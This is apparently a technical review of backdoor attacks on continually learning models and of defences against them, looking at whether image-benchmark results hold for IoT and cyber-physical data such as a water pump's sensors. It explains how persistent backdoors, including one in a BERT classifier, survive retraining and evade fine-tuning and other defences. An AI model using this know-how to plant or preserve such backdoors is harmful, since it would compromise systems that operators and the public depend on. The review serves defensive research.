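# Defences against backdoors in continual learning, and whether they work on IoT and cyber-physical data

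## Continual learning, backdoors and how a defence is measured

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. When the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives the output the attacker wants; on other inputs it works as usual. Continual learning means training one model on data that arrive in sequence, while trying to keep what it learned earlier. Suppose a water company uses such a model to label each minute of a pump's pressure, flow and vibration readings "normal" or "faulty". Every month the company trains the model further on the latest data, because the pump wears and demand changes with the seasons. An attacker gains control of the vibration sensor. For a few weeks, while the pump is running well, the attacker occasionally makes the sensor report the vibration of a failing bearing with a faint, regular ripple added.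 The company's records label those minutes "normal" because the pump was fine, so at the next update the model learns to treat the faulty pattern as normal when it comes with the ripple. Months later the bearing does fail, the attacker switches the ripple on, and no alarm sounds. The ripple is the trigger, "normal" is the target label, and the share of training examples that the attacker altered is the poisoning rate.

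On small image benchmarks, some defences stop nearly all backdoor attacks on continual learning. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, cut the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label from over 25% to under 0.1%. There is much less evidence for the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning networked devices such as meters and sensors, and for cyber-physical systems (CPS), meaning computers that sense and control a physical process such as a water plant or a power grid. Most tests of defences on such data used models that were trained only once, and work on models that keep learning has mostly been about attacks. For instance, Salish and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS*, planted a backdoor in a network-traffic detector that learns continually and left defences to future work. The image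 finding that seems safest to carry over is that methods that stop a model from forgetting can also keep a backdoor alive. The near-zero attack success rates seem less safe to carry over, because several of the defences need labels, or many examples of each class, that a water company may not have.

### Forgetting and its remedies

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers, its weights. Training on new data changes the weights to reduce error on those data, and ordinary training does not protect the values that older data relied on. This causes catastrophic forgetting, a rapid and drastic loss of earlier learning. Experiments in 1989 and 1990 revealed the problem. Researchers in the 1980s had expected the many small weight changes to more or less cancel out, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024).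 The same network can learn old and new data well if training mixes them, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity.

Experimenters usually divide the data into a sequence of batches called tasks. A task might be two new classes of image or one month of sensor readings. In class-incremental learning, each task brings new classes, and the model must tell apart all the classes it has met so far. In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same but the conditions change, as with the pump monitor. Task-incremental learning is easier because the model is told at test time which task an input belongs to. Real systems do not always fit these settings. A network attack detector, for example, meets new kinds of attack over time but sees harmless traffic every day. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks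 and Continual Learning Approach*, object that earlier experiments confined harmless traffic to the first task, and they add a setting in which it appears in every task.

One family of remedies puts a penalty on changing weights that mattered earlier. The best-known member is elastic weight consolidation, from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After learning an old task A, the network learns a new task B by minimising

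$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2$$

$\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\theta_i$ for one of them. $\mathcal{L}_B(\theta)$ is the ordinary training loss on task B. $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ when training on A ended, so the bracket is the distance the weight has moved since then. $F_i$, the weight's entry in the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the loss on A rises when that weight moves. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. If $\lambda = 2$ and two weights each move by 0.5, the penalty is 2.5 for a weight with $F = 10$ and 0.025 for one with $F = 0.1$, so the network will learn B mostly by changing the second.

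Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare each term to a spring that ties a weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more. They derive the squared distance from Bayes' rule. What the network learned from A becomes the starting belief for B, which they approximate with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the old value and narrower where $F_i$ is large. They tested the method on handwritten digits, using a different fixed shuffling of the pixels for each task. Plain training forgot the first shuffling. An equal penalty on every weight protected it much better but kept the network from learning the second properly, and only the weighted penalty allowed both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the comparison and again found much less forgetting, though new tasks were learned slightly less well.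 Such penalties work less well in class-incremental learning. On network traffic, with harmless traffic only in the first task, Ariffin and colleagues found that elastic weight consolidation ended at 3% accuracy. The penalty can also weaken security, because if a backdoor sits in weights that the old task needs, the penalty preserves the backdoor too.

Replay is the most common alternative. The system keeps a small store of old examples, called the replay buffer, and mixes them into later training so that the network reduces its error on old and new data together. The buffer can be small because a network needs fewer examples to retain a skill than to learn it. Ariffin and colleagues' detector finished above 99% accuracy with 1% of each class's past training data in the buffer, whether or not harmless traffic recurred. But if a poisoned example gets into the buffer, the network learns the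 trigger again at every update. Some systems store no examples and train a second network to generate imitations of old data, but the trigger can spread to other classes in the generated data. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) poisoned only the task that contained the digits 0 and 1, and later found the trigger on generated 2s and 3s as well.

The remaining family of methods gives each task its own part of the network, either a subset of the existing neurons or a new module, often called an expert. Methods that use experts freeze the old ones and must then choose an expert for each input. Lin and colleagues do this by comparing the input with stored averages of each class. Later training cannot overwrite a frozen expert, so a backdoor it learned from one month of poisoned data stays until somebody replaces or repairs the expert.

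### What counts as a backdoor

Salish and Kuniyilh write the definition as two conditions:

$$f_\theta(x) = y, \qquad f_\theta(x \oplus \delta) = y^*$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x$ is an input without the trigger, and $y$ is its correct label. $x \oplus \delta$ is the same input with the trigger $\delta$ added, and $y^*$ is the target label. For the pump, $x$ is a minute of readings from a failing bearing, $y$ is "faulty", $\delta$ is the ripple and $y^*$ is "normal". No real model meets the first condition on every input, so in practice it means that the backdoored model makes about as many mistakes on inputs without the trigger as a model with no backdoor. In continual learning, the attacker also needs the second condition to hold after training on later, clean tasks. A backdoor designed to do this is called a persistent backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks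 in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) found that ordinary backdoors failed after two or three more tasks, while the ones they had designed to last survived.

Ordinary data poisoning, unlike a backdoor, aims to make the model worse overall. Ariffin and colleagues tested both attacks on the same detector. When they gave every example in the replay buffer a wrong label, overall accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%, which any operator would notice. For the backdoor, they altered the packet timing of some stored examples and labelled those examples harmless. Accuracy stayed above 97%, but they estimated that 95 to 100% of the attack traffic with the altered timing passed as harmless.

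Adversarial examples also differ from backdoors in that the attacker leaves the training alone and alters an input at test time, exploiting mistakes that a clean model already makes. The two attacks can be hard to tell apart from the outside, especially when a single alteration works on many inputs. Guo and colleagues distinguish them on the grounds that a backdoor requires changing the model as well as the input. The distinction matters to a defender because cleaning the training data can prevent a backdoor from being planted but will not fix a weakness that clean models also have.

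### Where a defence can act

*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) lists four stages at which a defender can act: before training, during training, after training, and while the model is in use.

Purification removes suspected poisoned examples before or during training, often by running the examples through a network and looking for unusual groups in its internal activations. This requires the raw training data. How well it works can also depend on trusted validation data and access to those activations, as the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes.

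A defence can also change the training procedure. In the scheme of *SoK* (2025), the defender then has access to the data, the weights and the training settings. Anti-backdoor learning, for example, uses the fact that networks tend to learn a trigger faster than real features. It sets aside the examples whose loss drops suspiciously low early in training and later trains the network to unlearn them. Other methods of this kind reset suspicious weights to those of a clean model, but *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) points out that someone has to supply that model.

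After training, the defender can inspect and repair the model. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that pushes inputs towards that label, and treats an unusually small pattern as a likely trigger. It needs a clean dataset, which *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes as a limitation.

The defender can screen each input while the model is in use. STRIP, as described in *Model X-ray* (2024), overlays the input with many clean samples and checks whether the model's predictions change. They vary for a clean input, but a strong trigger keeps producing the same prediction. The defender therefore needs a stock of clean samples and must run the model many times for every decision, which is a heavy load for a small device such as one attached to a pump.

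Most of these are fixed-model defences, designed for a model that is trained once and then left unchanged. Continual learning undermines them. By December the company may have deleted the data from January, so it can't filter them again. If the replay buffer still holds a poisoned example, the July update can undo a repair made in June. Whether a defence works also depends on how the attacker gets in. A filter on incoming data may catch a compromised sensor, but it will miss an attacker who writes directly to the replay buffer, as Ariffin and colleagues assume, or one who tampers with the training code, as in one of the two attacks by Guo and colleagues.

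### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe how well a defence works. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label, so the defender wants it low. Say the company tests its monitor on 1,000 ordinary minutes and the model labels 960 correctly, a clean accuracy of 96%. The company then takes 200 minutes from failing bearings and adds the ripple, and the model calls 180 of them normal, an ASR of 90%. With a defence the counts are 940 and 10. Clean accuracy is now 94% and ASR 5%, so the defence has cost two points of accuracy and blocked most of the attack. (All 200 minutes have to come from a faulty pump. Healthy minutes would get the label "normal" anyway and inflate the rate.)

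With several tasks, Lin and colleagues average over them:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{M_i}{T_i} \times 100\%$$

$N$ is the number of tasks, $T_i$ the number of triggered test inputs from task $i$, and $M_i$ the number of those that the model classified as the target label. Clean accuracy is also averaged over tasks. Averaging can hide an attack that succeeds on only one task. For example, an ASR of 90% on one task and zero on four others averages 18%.

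An ASR of 5% means little by itself. Even an unattacked monitor misses some faults, and if it labels 4% of faulty minutes normal, a backdoor defence should not be expected to bring the ASR much below 4%. Some continual learners also resist a given attack without any defence. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, ER-ACE, a replay method with no protection against backdoors, finished with an ASR of 0.84% on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. Under the same kind of attack, its ASR reached 52.10% on the ten-class version, CIFAR-10. A useless defence added to ER-ACE on CIFAR-100 would therefore have appeared to work very well, with an ASR below 1%.

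A fair test therefore compares results with and without the defence, using the same model, data and attack. Lin and colleagues make this comparison on CIFAR-100, with a separate expert for each task in both cases. Averaged over three runs, ASR was 27.54% without the defence and 0.08% with it. Their other baseline, a replay method called DER++, had an ASR of 35.80%, but it has no separate experts, so a comparison with it alone would not have separated the effect of the defence from any effect of the experts.

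Some researchers test once, after the last task, and others test after every task. A single test at the end is a poor choice for backdoors, because the model is in use after every update and an attacker can trigger the backdoor before the last task. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BadGCL*, study models that learn from graphs, such as papers linked by citations. They track ASR across the tasks and report how far it falls, which they call backdoor forgetting. In one class-incremental run of 35 tasks, an ordinary backdoor worked on practically every triggered input at the start, but its ASR then fell by 96.95 points to finish at 3.05%. Somebody who tested only at the end would have found a nearly harmless model and credited any defence in use.

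A backdoor can also lie dormant and become active during later, clean training, as in one of the attacks by Guo and colleagues. Lin and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) only after the last task, so it may have been higher than their reported 0.08% earlier. Frozen experts make a large change in ASR less likely, but the choice between experts changes as new ones are added.

ASR also needs to be counted directly. Ariffin and colleagues reported it after each task that followed an attack on the buffer, but they inferred it by taking how many more mistakes the poisoned model made than a clean one and dividing by the number of newly triggered samples. Three of their nine estimates exceeded 100%, including one of 220%. They attribute this to very small samples (20 in one case) and to triggers left in the test set from earlier rounds. The other six estimates are between 95 and 100%.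 The attack clearly worked, but the exact figures are less reliable than a direct count on a fresh test set would be.

### Sensor and network data

Sensor data usually reach a model as windows, which are stretches of consecutive readings, each used as one example. Each sensor or variable in a window is a channel. If the pump monitor reads its three channels once a second, a one-minute window is a table of 180 numbers. Network data often come as flow records, each summarising the packets exchanged in a single connection. In CICIDS2017, the benchmark that Ariffin and colleagues use, each record has 78 features, including packet counts, byte counts and the gaps between packets. A trigger in such data may be a ripple on one channel or a pattern of packet timing that the attacker creates by pacing the transmission, rather than a white square in the corner of a picture.

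Labels are scarce, because an engineer or a security analyst has to decide what each stretch of data shows. The data also change. Salish and Kuniyilh list sensor drift, ageing devices, firmware updates and the seasons among the causes of concept drift, a change over time in the data or in how inputs relate to outputs. (A defence that looks for unusual data may then mistake a worn bearing for an attack.)

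Finally, the events that matter are rare. About 77% of the flows in the prepared CICIDS2017 data are harmless, so a detector that called everything harmless would score about 77% accuracy. When Ariffin and colleagues let harmless traffic recur in every task, the final accuracy of elastic weight consolidation rose from 3% to 77.0%, about the same as that detector would score. The Heartbleed attack class has 11 flows out of 1.14 million, and only two of them are in the test set, so an attack success rate for Heartbleed could only be 0, 50 or 100%.

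## Experiments on whether later training or standard defences remove a backdoor

Continued training might remove a backdoor, because every clean update changes the model's weights and clean data do not reinforce its response to a trigger. Experiments on this seem to disagree. Zhong and colleagues found that poison in one task damaged a model's performance on earlier and later tasks, even when they had altered only 0.1% of that task's training examples. Guo and colleagues found that ordinary backdoors faded after two or three more tasks. Both can be right, because the two groups used different images, triggers and measures of success, and their learners differed in how much they retained of anything they had learned.

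### Poison that spreads and poison that fades

The worry that continual learning protects backdoors goes back at least to Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*. They argued that elastic weight consolidation would retain a planted rule along with everything else. Their experiments on shuffled handwritten digits tested something narrower. The attacker always poisoned the last task, so no clean training followed that could have washed the backdoor out. What the experiments do show is that poison can reach back to a task learned earlier. With 1% poison in every task except the first, the model got only about 39% of triggered first-task images right. With poison in the last two tasks alone, it got about 83% right, so the backward effect was weak. (Both percentages follow from the accuracies that Umer and colleagues report for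 test sets in which half the images carried the trigger.)

Zhong and colleagues tested 11 learners, using methods that included weight penalties, replay and separate parts of the network. Their main benchmark was again shuffled digits, in ten tasks. In either the first or the last task, they stamped a small checkerboard trigger in the corner of 5% of the training images and labelled those images as the task's first class. They then measured accuracy on triggered images from all ten tasks. One learner, DGR, replays generated imitations of old data. When they poisoned its first task, its accuracy on triggered images fell to nearly zero on every later task. When they poisoned its last task, accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by only about 30%.

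They attribute the difference to competition between the trigger and the real features of the image. If the poison comes late, the network has already learned useful features, and the measures against forgetting protect them. If it comes early, the same measures protect the response to the trigger.

With 0.1% of images (60 of 60,000) poisoned in the first task, the learner with elastic weight consolidation averaged 14.48% accuracy on triggered images, roughly 80 points below its level without an attack. This does not mean the ASR was 85.52%, because Zhong and colleagues wanted the trigger to cause mistakes of any kind and counted any wrong label as a success, not just the target label.

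Guo and colleagues used a harder benchmark, CIFAR-10 photographs split into five tasks of two classes each, and an attacker who wanted the network to output one particular label. They planted three published backdoors in the first task: a fixed patch, a patch that varies from image to image, and a nearly invisible pattern on correctly labelled images. They trained the network with LwF (learning without forgetting), which uses the old model's predictions as extra training targets. They based their finding that these backdoors failed after two or three tasks on heat maps of which part of a picture the network relied on. At first the network relied on the trigger and classified a dog as a cat, but later it relied on the dog's face and classified it correctly.

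Those maps show individual pictures, and the success rates are less clear-cut. The three backdoors still had average ASRs of 73 to 75% over the five tasks. If a backdoor with a 75% average had worked every time for the first three tasks, it would have averaged 37.5% over the last two. That would be a large decline, but the attack would still succeed often enough to concern a defender.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how well the learners retain what they have learned. Existing methods do very well on shuffled digits and much worse on photographs. Zhong and colleagues found that their attack spread less when they repeated it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They suspect that the learners were forgetting the backdoor along with everything else, and they expect better learners to be more vulnerable. The trigger also matters, because in the digit experiments the checkerboard appears to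 have stayed in the same corner while each task scrambled the digits differently, which would make it the most consistent pattern in the sequence. A half-forgotten trigger may also still cause errors, which was enough for the attacker in one study, but fail to produce the specific label that the attacker needed in the other.

On this account, a fading backdoor should not reassure a company much, because the model would often be losing real knowledge too. The account does not cover every case, though. In one experiment by Guo and colleagues, DGR had a clean accuracy of only 22% on shuffled digits before any attack, but a backdoor they had designed to last still reached an ASR of 91%. They do not report how often DGR would have chosen the target label without an attack, but a learner can apparently forget most of what it learned and still keep a backdoor.

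### More updates, more chances

Continual learning also gives an attacker more opportunities. Suppose the attacker has a probability $p$ of poisoning any one task, independently of the others, and the model learns $n$ tasks. The attacker fails every time with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the probability of at least one success is

$$P(\text{at least one poisoned task}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Zhong and colleagues assume that an attacker has a probability $p = 0.3$ of poisoning each of $n = 10$ tasks. The attacker then has a probability of about 97% ($1 - 0.7^{10}$) of poisoning at least one task, compared with 30% for a model trained once, and poisons $np = 3$ tasks on average. The researchers therefore poisoned three of the ten tasks, at 1% each, and did at least as much damage as with 5% in a single task. The attack also worked when each poisoned task contained only part of the checkerboard. A company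 that checks one month's data at a time would therefore have fewer altered examples and a less complete pattern to find.

Even with a smaller $p$ of 5% a month, the pump monitor has a 46% chance of at least one poisoned update in a year. This assumes the months are independent, which is doubtful. An attacker who controls the vibration sensor in March probably still controls it in April, so poisoned months would come in runs. For the same average $p$, a given year is then less likely to contain any poisoned updates, but a year that does will contain more of them.

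The formula includes every poisoned task, even those whose backdoors may have faded by the time the attacker wants to use them. If each backdoor lasts for three tasks, including the one that planted it, the chance of a working backdoor at any moment is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%, however long the model has been in use. If backdoors never fade, the chance approaches 100% as the model learns more tasks, so persistence matters more the longer a system runs.

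### Why some backdoors last

Guo and colleagues built two backdoors to survive later training. The "blind" one requires the attacker to tamper with training code that the victim then runs on every task. The "latent" one requires the attacker to control the training of a single task, and all the other training is clean. Both require more access than a compromised sensor provides. The water company would be more exposed through a pre-trained model or training script from someone else.

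The latent backdoor lasts because some neurons barely change. The researchers trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on the first CIFAR-10 task. They used the Fisher information, the measure of importance in elastic weight consolidation, to find 200 neurons that mattered for that task, and picked another 200 at random. Over the next four tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average and those of the random ones by 0.36. An appendix gives 0.30 and 0.90 for the same comparison, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size. Different tasks also relied mostly on different neurons, with an overlap of at most 6.4% between any two tasks. Learning later tasks therefore requires little change to a rule stored in neurons that matter to the first task.

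The learner in that experiment, A-GEM, replays stored examples and does not penalise changes to important weights, so neurons can be stable without such a penalty. Guo and colleagues also checked that stability made the difference by comparing backdoors in stable and random neurons. Over 20 runs, the backdoor in stable neurons kept working through all five tasks, while the one in random neurons began to fail at the second.

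They tested both backdoors on six learners. SI and EWC penalise changes to important weights, XdG switches on a different subset of neurons for each task, and LwF, DGR and A-GEM work as described above. These are the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Learner | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, latent backdoor | ASR, latent backdoor | ASR, blind backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
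| SI | 81 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| EWC | 86 | 82 | 90 | 95 |
| XdG | 86 | 78 | 82 | 89 |
| LwF | 88 | 83 | 90 | 95 |
| DGR | 64 | 63 | 89 | 94 |
| A-GEM | 91 | 88 | 93 | 92 |

Across three image benchmarks and two networks, ASR ranged from 82 to 95% for the latent backdoor and from 85 to 99% for the blind one. None of the methods for preventing forgetting gave much protection. XdG did best, which is consistent with it being the exception when Zhong and colleagues gave their learners the task each image came from. Its subsets of neurons overlap relatively little, so the trigger has fewer routes from one task to another. The latent backdoor still worked on XdG about four times in five. It also lowered XdG's clean accuracy by eight points, which a company might notice if it knew what accuracy to expect.

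The effect also appears in text. Guo and colleagues trained the language model BERT with XdG to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, two per task. The trigger was the name of a baseball player, added to posts about ice hockey so that the model would classify them as baseball. ASR averaged 93.4% over ten tasks and was lowest after the last one, at 85%. A clean model might also misclassify some of these posts because of the player's name, so without its error rate on the same posts, it is unclear how much of the 93.4% is due to the backdoor.

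Ten tasks is also few for a deployed model. On the digit benchmarks, ASR fell by an average of up to two points per task, which would matter over several years of monthly updates. Li and colleagues adapted the latent backdoor to longer sequences of 20 to 35 tasks on graph data. Its final ASR was 78 to 85% in task-incremental learning, but only 3 to 6% in class-incremental learning.

Some of that collapse may be due to the move from images to graphs. The adapted attack also badly damaged the model itself, with clean accuracy at 39% in one class-incremental run, against 78% without an attack. The number of available labels matters too. In the task-incremental runs, the model knew the task and usually chose between two labels, so guessing would produce the target label about half the time. Ordinary graph backdoors ended with ASRs of 47 to 69% in those runs and 3 to 7% in the class-incremental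 ones. The higher figures may be due only to the model having fewer wrong labels to choose from. Guo and colleagues ran task-based experiments, so their high ASRs may not hold for a model that keeps gaining classes. The pump monitor always has the same two labels, which makes it more like the setting where backdoors lasted.

Li and colleagues' own backdoor, BadGCL, was better designed and survived in both settings. They built it so that learning the trigger would change the weights in much the same direction as learning the clean first task. Anything that protects the clean knowledge then tends to protect the backdoor too. BadGCL's final ASR was at least 95% in every main comparison, and clean accuracy usually stayed within about two points of the unattacked model's.

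They also replaced the fifth, tenth or fifteenth task with a repeat of the first, poisoned one, and ASR rose each time. They call this a benign revisit, but it is not clear whether the repeated task included the poisoned examples as well as the clean ones. If clean examples were enough to raise ASR, then in any system with seasonal data, each January's data would strengthen a backdoor planted the January before.

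### Fine-tuning and flat regions

A defender can fine-tune the model on a small set of trusted, clean examples instead of waiting for routine updates to remove a backdoor. This defence deliberately uses catastrophic forgetting. The clean examples preserve ordinary performance, but none contains the trigger, so the model can lose its response to the trigger without increasing its training error.

In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) studied how fine-tuning removes a backdoor by testing models at points on the straight line between the weights before and after fine-tuning. Towards the fine-tuned weights, accuracy on clean images hardly changed, but the loss on triggered images rose steadily and the attack success rate (ASR) fell to almost zero. Fine-tuning had moved the model from a region of weights where the backdoor works to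 one where the model performs only the clean task.

How far the model must move depends on the shape of the loss. If the backdoor's loss is at a minimum and fine-tuning then changes the weights by $\Delta$, the new loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trigger}}(\theta+\Delta) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{trigger}}(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{trigger}}$ measures how badly the model fails to give the target label on triggered inputs, and $H$ describes how sharply that loss curves around the current weights $\theta$. If a single weight moves by 0.5, the loss rises by 1.25 when the curvature is 10 and by 0.0125 when it is 0.1. In a flat region, where the curvature is low, the weights can move a long way before the backdoor stops working.

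Pham and colleagues put this to the test with an attacker who trains the whole model and then hands it over. They prepared backdoored models in flat regions and also gave them a round of clean training, with measures against forgetting, before the defender received them. The defender had 5% of the data to fine-tune with and tried four methods. Two were plain fine-tuning, at a lower and a higher learning rate (the size of each weight change). The third, NAD, fine-tunes one copy of the model and uses it as a teacher for another. The fourth, FT-SAM, fine-tunes with an optimiser that itself looks for flat regions. The table gives the ASR that remained on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for a simple patch trigger:

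| How the attacker trained the model | Plain, lower rate | Plain, higher rate | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.08 | 1.79 | 1.21 | 2.50 |
| Flat region only | 28.60 | 3.14 | 0.72 | 99.99 |
| Clean round with EWC only | 96.31 | 40.52 | 80.00 | 6.13 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Only the backdoor that combined flatness with the clean round survived all four methods. Flatness defeated FT-SAM but made little difference to the other three, while the clean round helped against those three but hardly at all against FT-SAM. The results on traffic signs were similar, with the three stronger methods reducing an ordinary backdoor to between 0.2 and 3.1% but leaving the combined version at 100%.

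On traffic signs, plain fine-tuning at the lower rate left even the ordinary backdoor at 93%, compared with 14% on CIFAR-10. Routine updates in continual learning are likely to resemble this gentle fine-tuning, since they are supposed to disturb old knowledge as little as possible. Some continual learners also seek flat regions deliberately, because flatness reduces forgetting. The second row of the table comes closest to that case, with poisoned data and a flatness-seeking optimiser but no further help from the attacker. A company that trained this way and then relied on FT-SAM could be left with a fully working backdoor.

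Stronger fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, all four methods reduced the ordinary patch backdoor's success rate to around 10% or less, but clean accuracy fell from about 90% to between 37% and 73%, which would make the model useless for many purposes.

Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2024), in *Attack On Prompt*, found the same trade-off in learners that keep a large pre-trained image model frozen. These learners train only small sets of numbers, called prompts, and select the ones that best match each input. They are appealing for privacy because they don't need to store old examples. In the attack, a supplier of data for one class altered 25 images, 0.1% of the training set, without changing any labels. On a sequence of ten tasks, ASR was between 95 and 100% for all six learners tested. On 20 tasks it was lower for all six,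 falling to 71% for CODA-Prompt. An existing attack not adapted to continual learning did far worse, with a final ASR of 10 to 58% after five tasks on a benchmark of bird photographs.

Plain fine-tuning left the adapted backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) at 97 to 99%. Feature shift tuning, which resets the classifier's final layer and pushes its weights away from their old values, brought ASR to zero. However, with 1,200 stored images, clean accuracy fell from about 62% to between 54 and 57%, and one run with 600 images ended at 41%. The method also needs stored examples from every task, which these learners were designed not to need.

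Nguyen and colleagues tested their trigger on models that nobody had attacked, a control that would benefit other studies of persistence. An early version of the trigger fooled these clean models between 34 and 97% of the time. It had become an adversarial example, which works without a planted rule, so it would have seemed to survive any amount of later training. After they changed how they optimised the trigger, the rate on clean models fell to zero.

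### Standard defences against backdoors built to last

Unlike fine-tuning, some defences look for the trigger itself. Guo and colleagues tried two fixed-model defences on their latent backdoor. One of them, SentiNet, assumes that a trigger is a small region that controls the prediction wherever it appears. It finds the part of an image that contributed most to the model's decision and pastes that part onto other images. If the model then gives them all the same label, the region probably contains a trigger. For example, pasting a dog's face onto other images should not make the model label them all as dogs, but pasting a trigger patch will make it label them all as the target class.

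I-BAU works on the model rather than on single inputs, and it does not need to know what the trigger looks like. It solves two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner problem is to find the single small change $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that causes the most errors when added to all $n$ clean examples $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$. In a backdoored model, $\delta$ should act much like the trigger. The outer problem is to adjust the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the right labels even when $\delta$ is added. Repeating the two steps should remove any shortcuts the model has, including the backdoor.

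Neither defence had much effect. The attack success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.895 with SentiNet and to 0.88 with I-BAU, while clean accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.81 and 0.79 respectively. However, Guo and colleagues had adapted the attack to each defence in advance, and they used only one model, ResNet18, and one learner, LwF. They report no test of the defences against an unadapted backdoor, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of persistence from that of the adaptation. It shows that a well-informed attacker can evade both methods, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform against someone who had simply tampered with a sensor.

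Two defences also failed in the prompt-based experiments, both on a learner called L2P. Neural Cleanse, the search for unusually small triggers, found nothing suspicious after the first, fifth or tenth task. STRIP, the overlay test, could not tell triggered inputs from clean ones at any point in the ten tasks. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that L2P kept selecting the same few prompts for triggered images, while its selections for clean images were more evenly spread. They suggested monitoring these selections, or removing prompts that are never selected for clean data, but tested neither idea.

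Li and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing five defences against BadGCL on a 35-task citation benchmark with a single replay learner. The defences lowered ASR from 99.46% to between 91.76% and 99.28% in task-incremental learning, and from 98.74% to between 89.42% and 98.46% in class-incremental learning. A²GBD had the largest effect, but it also lowered clean accuracy by eight to nine points. AGNNCert, which had the smallest effect, changes how the model combines information at test time and leaves the learned rule in place. AACL, which comes from research on continual learning, lowered ASR by less than three points in either setting.

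BadGCL was also hard to defend against, partly because it limits how conspicuous the trigger is in the graph. When Li and colleagues removed that limit, the backdoor lasted just as well without a defence, with a class-incremental ASR of 98.52%. But RIGBD, a defence that had left ASR at 94.15% with the limit in place, now reduced it to 69.82%. Whether a backdoor survives later training is therefore partly separate from whether it escapes a defence. Zhong and colleagues tested a defence on an ordinary backdoor by clustering the network's internal activations.

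## Early image experiments: activation clustering and decoy patterns

That test was one of the earliest attempts to protect a continual learner from backdoors. Zhong and colleagues tried to find and correct the poisoned examples. At about the same time, Muhammad Umer and Robi Polikar left the poisoned examples in place and tried to make them harmless by teaching the network a conspicuous pattern of the defender's own. Few others were working on the problem. In 2025, *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, by Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, still cited only two defences designed for continual learners, one of them by Umer and Polikar.

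### Finding the poisoned examples

A backdoored network may label both a real 0 and a triggered 7 as "0". It responds to the round shape in the first case and to the trigger in the second, so its internal activations should differ. Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks for this difference and needs no trusted clean data.

Zhong and colleagues run the method after each task. They sort the training examples by the network's predicted class and record each example's activations in the penultimate hidden layer. Independent component analysis reduces these activations to two numbers per example. The k-means algorithm then splits each class into two groups, placing each example with the nearer of two cluster centres.

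k-means produces two groups whether or not a class contains poison, so the defender has to judge whether the split means anything. One measure is the silhouette score. For a single point it is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the point's average distance to the others in its own group and $b$ its average distance to those in the other group. A point with $a = 1$ and $b = 5$ scores 0.8, and one with $a = 4$ and $b = 5$ scores 0.2. A high average means that the groups are well separated.

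Clean classes can split into groups too, for example sevens with and without a crossbar. Zhong and colleagues therefore also check each group's size. They treat a group as poisoned if its class has a high silhouette score and the group's size is close to the poisoning rate times the size of the training set. They then correct the group's labels and fine-tune the network on the corrected examples.

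They report one test, on the ten tasks of shuffled digits, with DGR as the learner. In the tenth task, they stamped the checkerboard on 3,000 images, 5% of the total, and labelled them 0. Class 0 had the highest silhouette score, and the average of the images in one of its groups reproduced the checkerboard. That group contained 3,021 images, of which 2,896 were poisoned:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{2896}{3000} = 96.5\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{2896}{3021} = 95.9\%$$

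The method missed 104 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 125 clean ones.

Even 104 images could matter. In the same study, 60 poisoned images in the first task were enough to ruin the learner that used elastic weight consolidation. If a defender deleted the flagged images, the remaining poisoning rate would be nearly 0.2%, almost twice the rate in that attack. Correcting the labels should work much better, because the training data would then contain about 28 correctly labelled images with the checkerboard for every mislabelled one. But Zhong and colleagues don't explain where the correct labels would come from outside an experiment.

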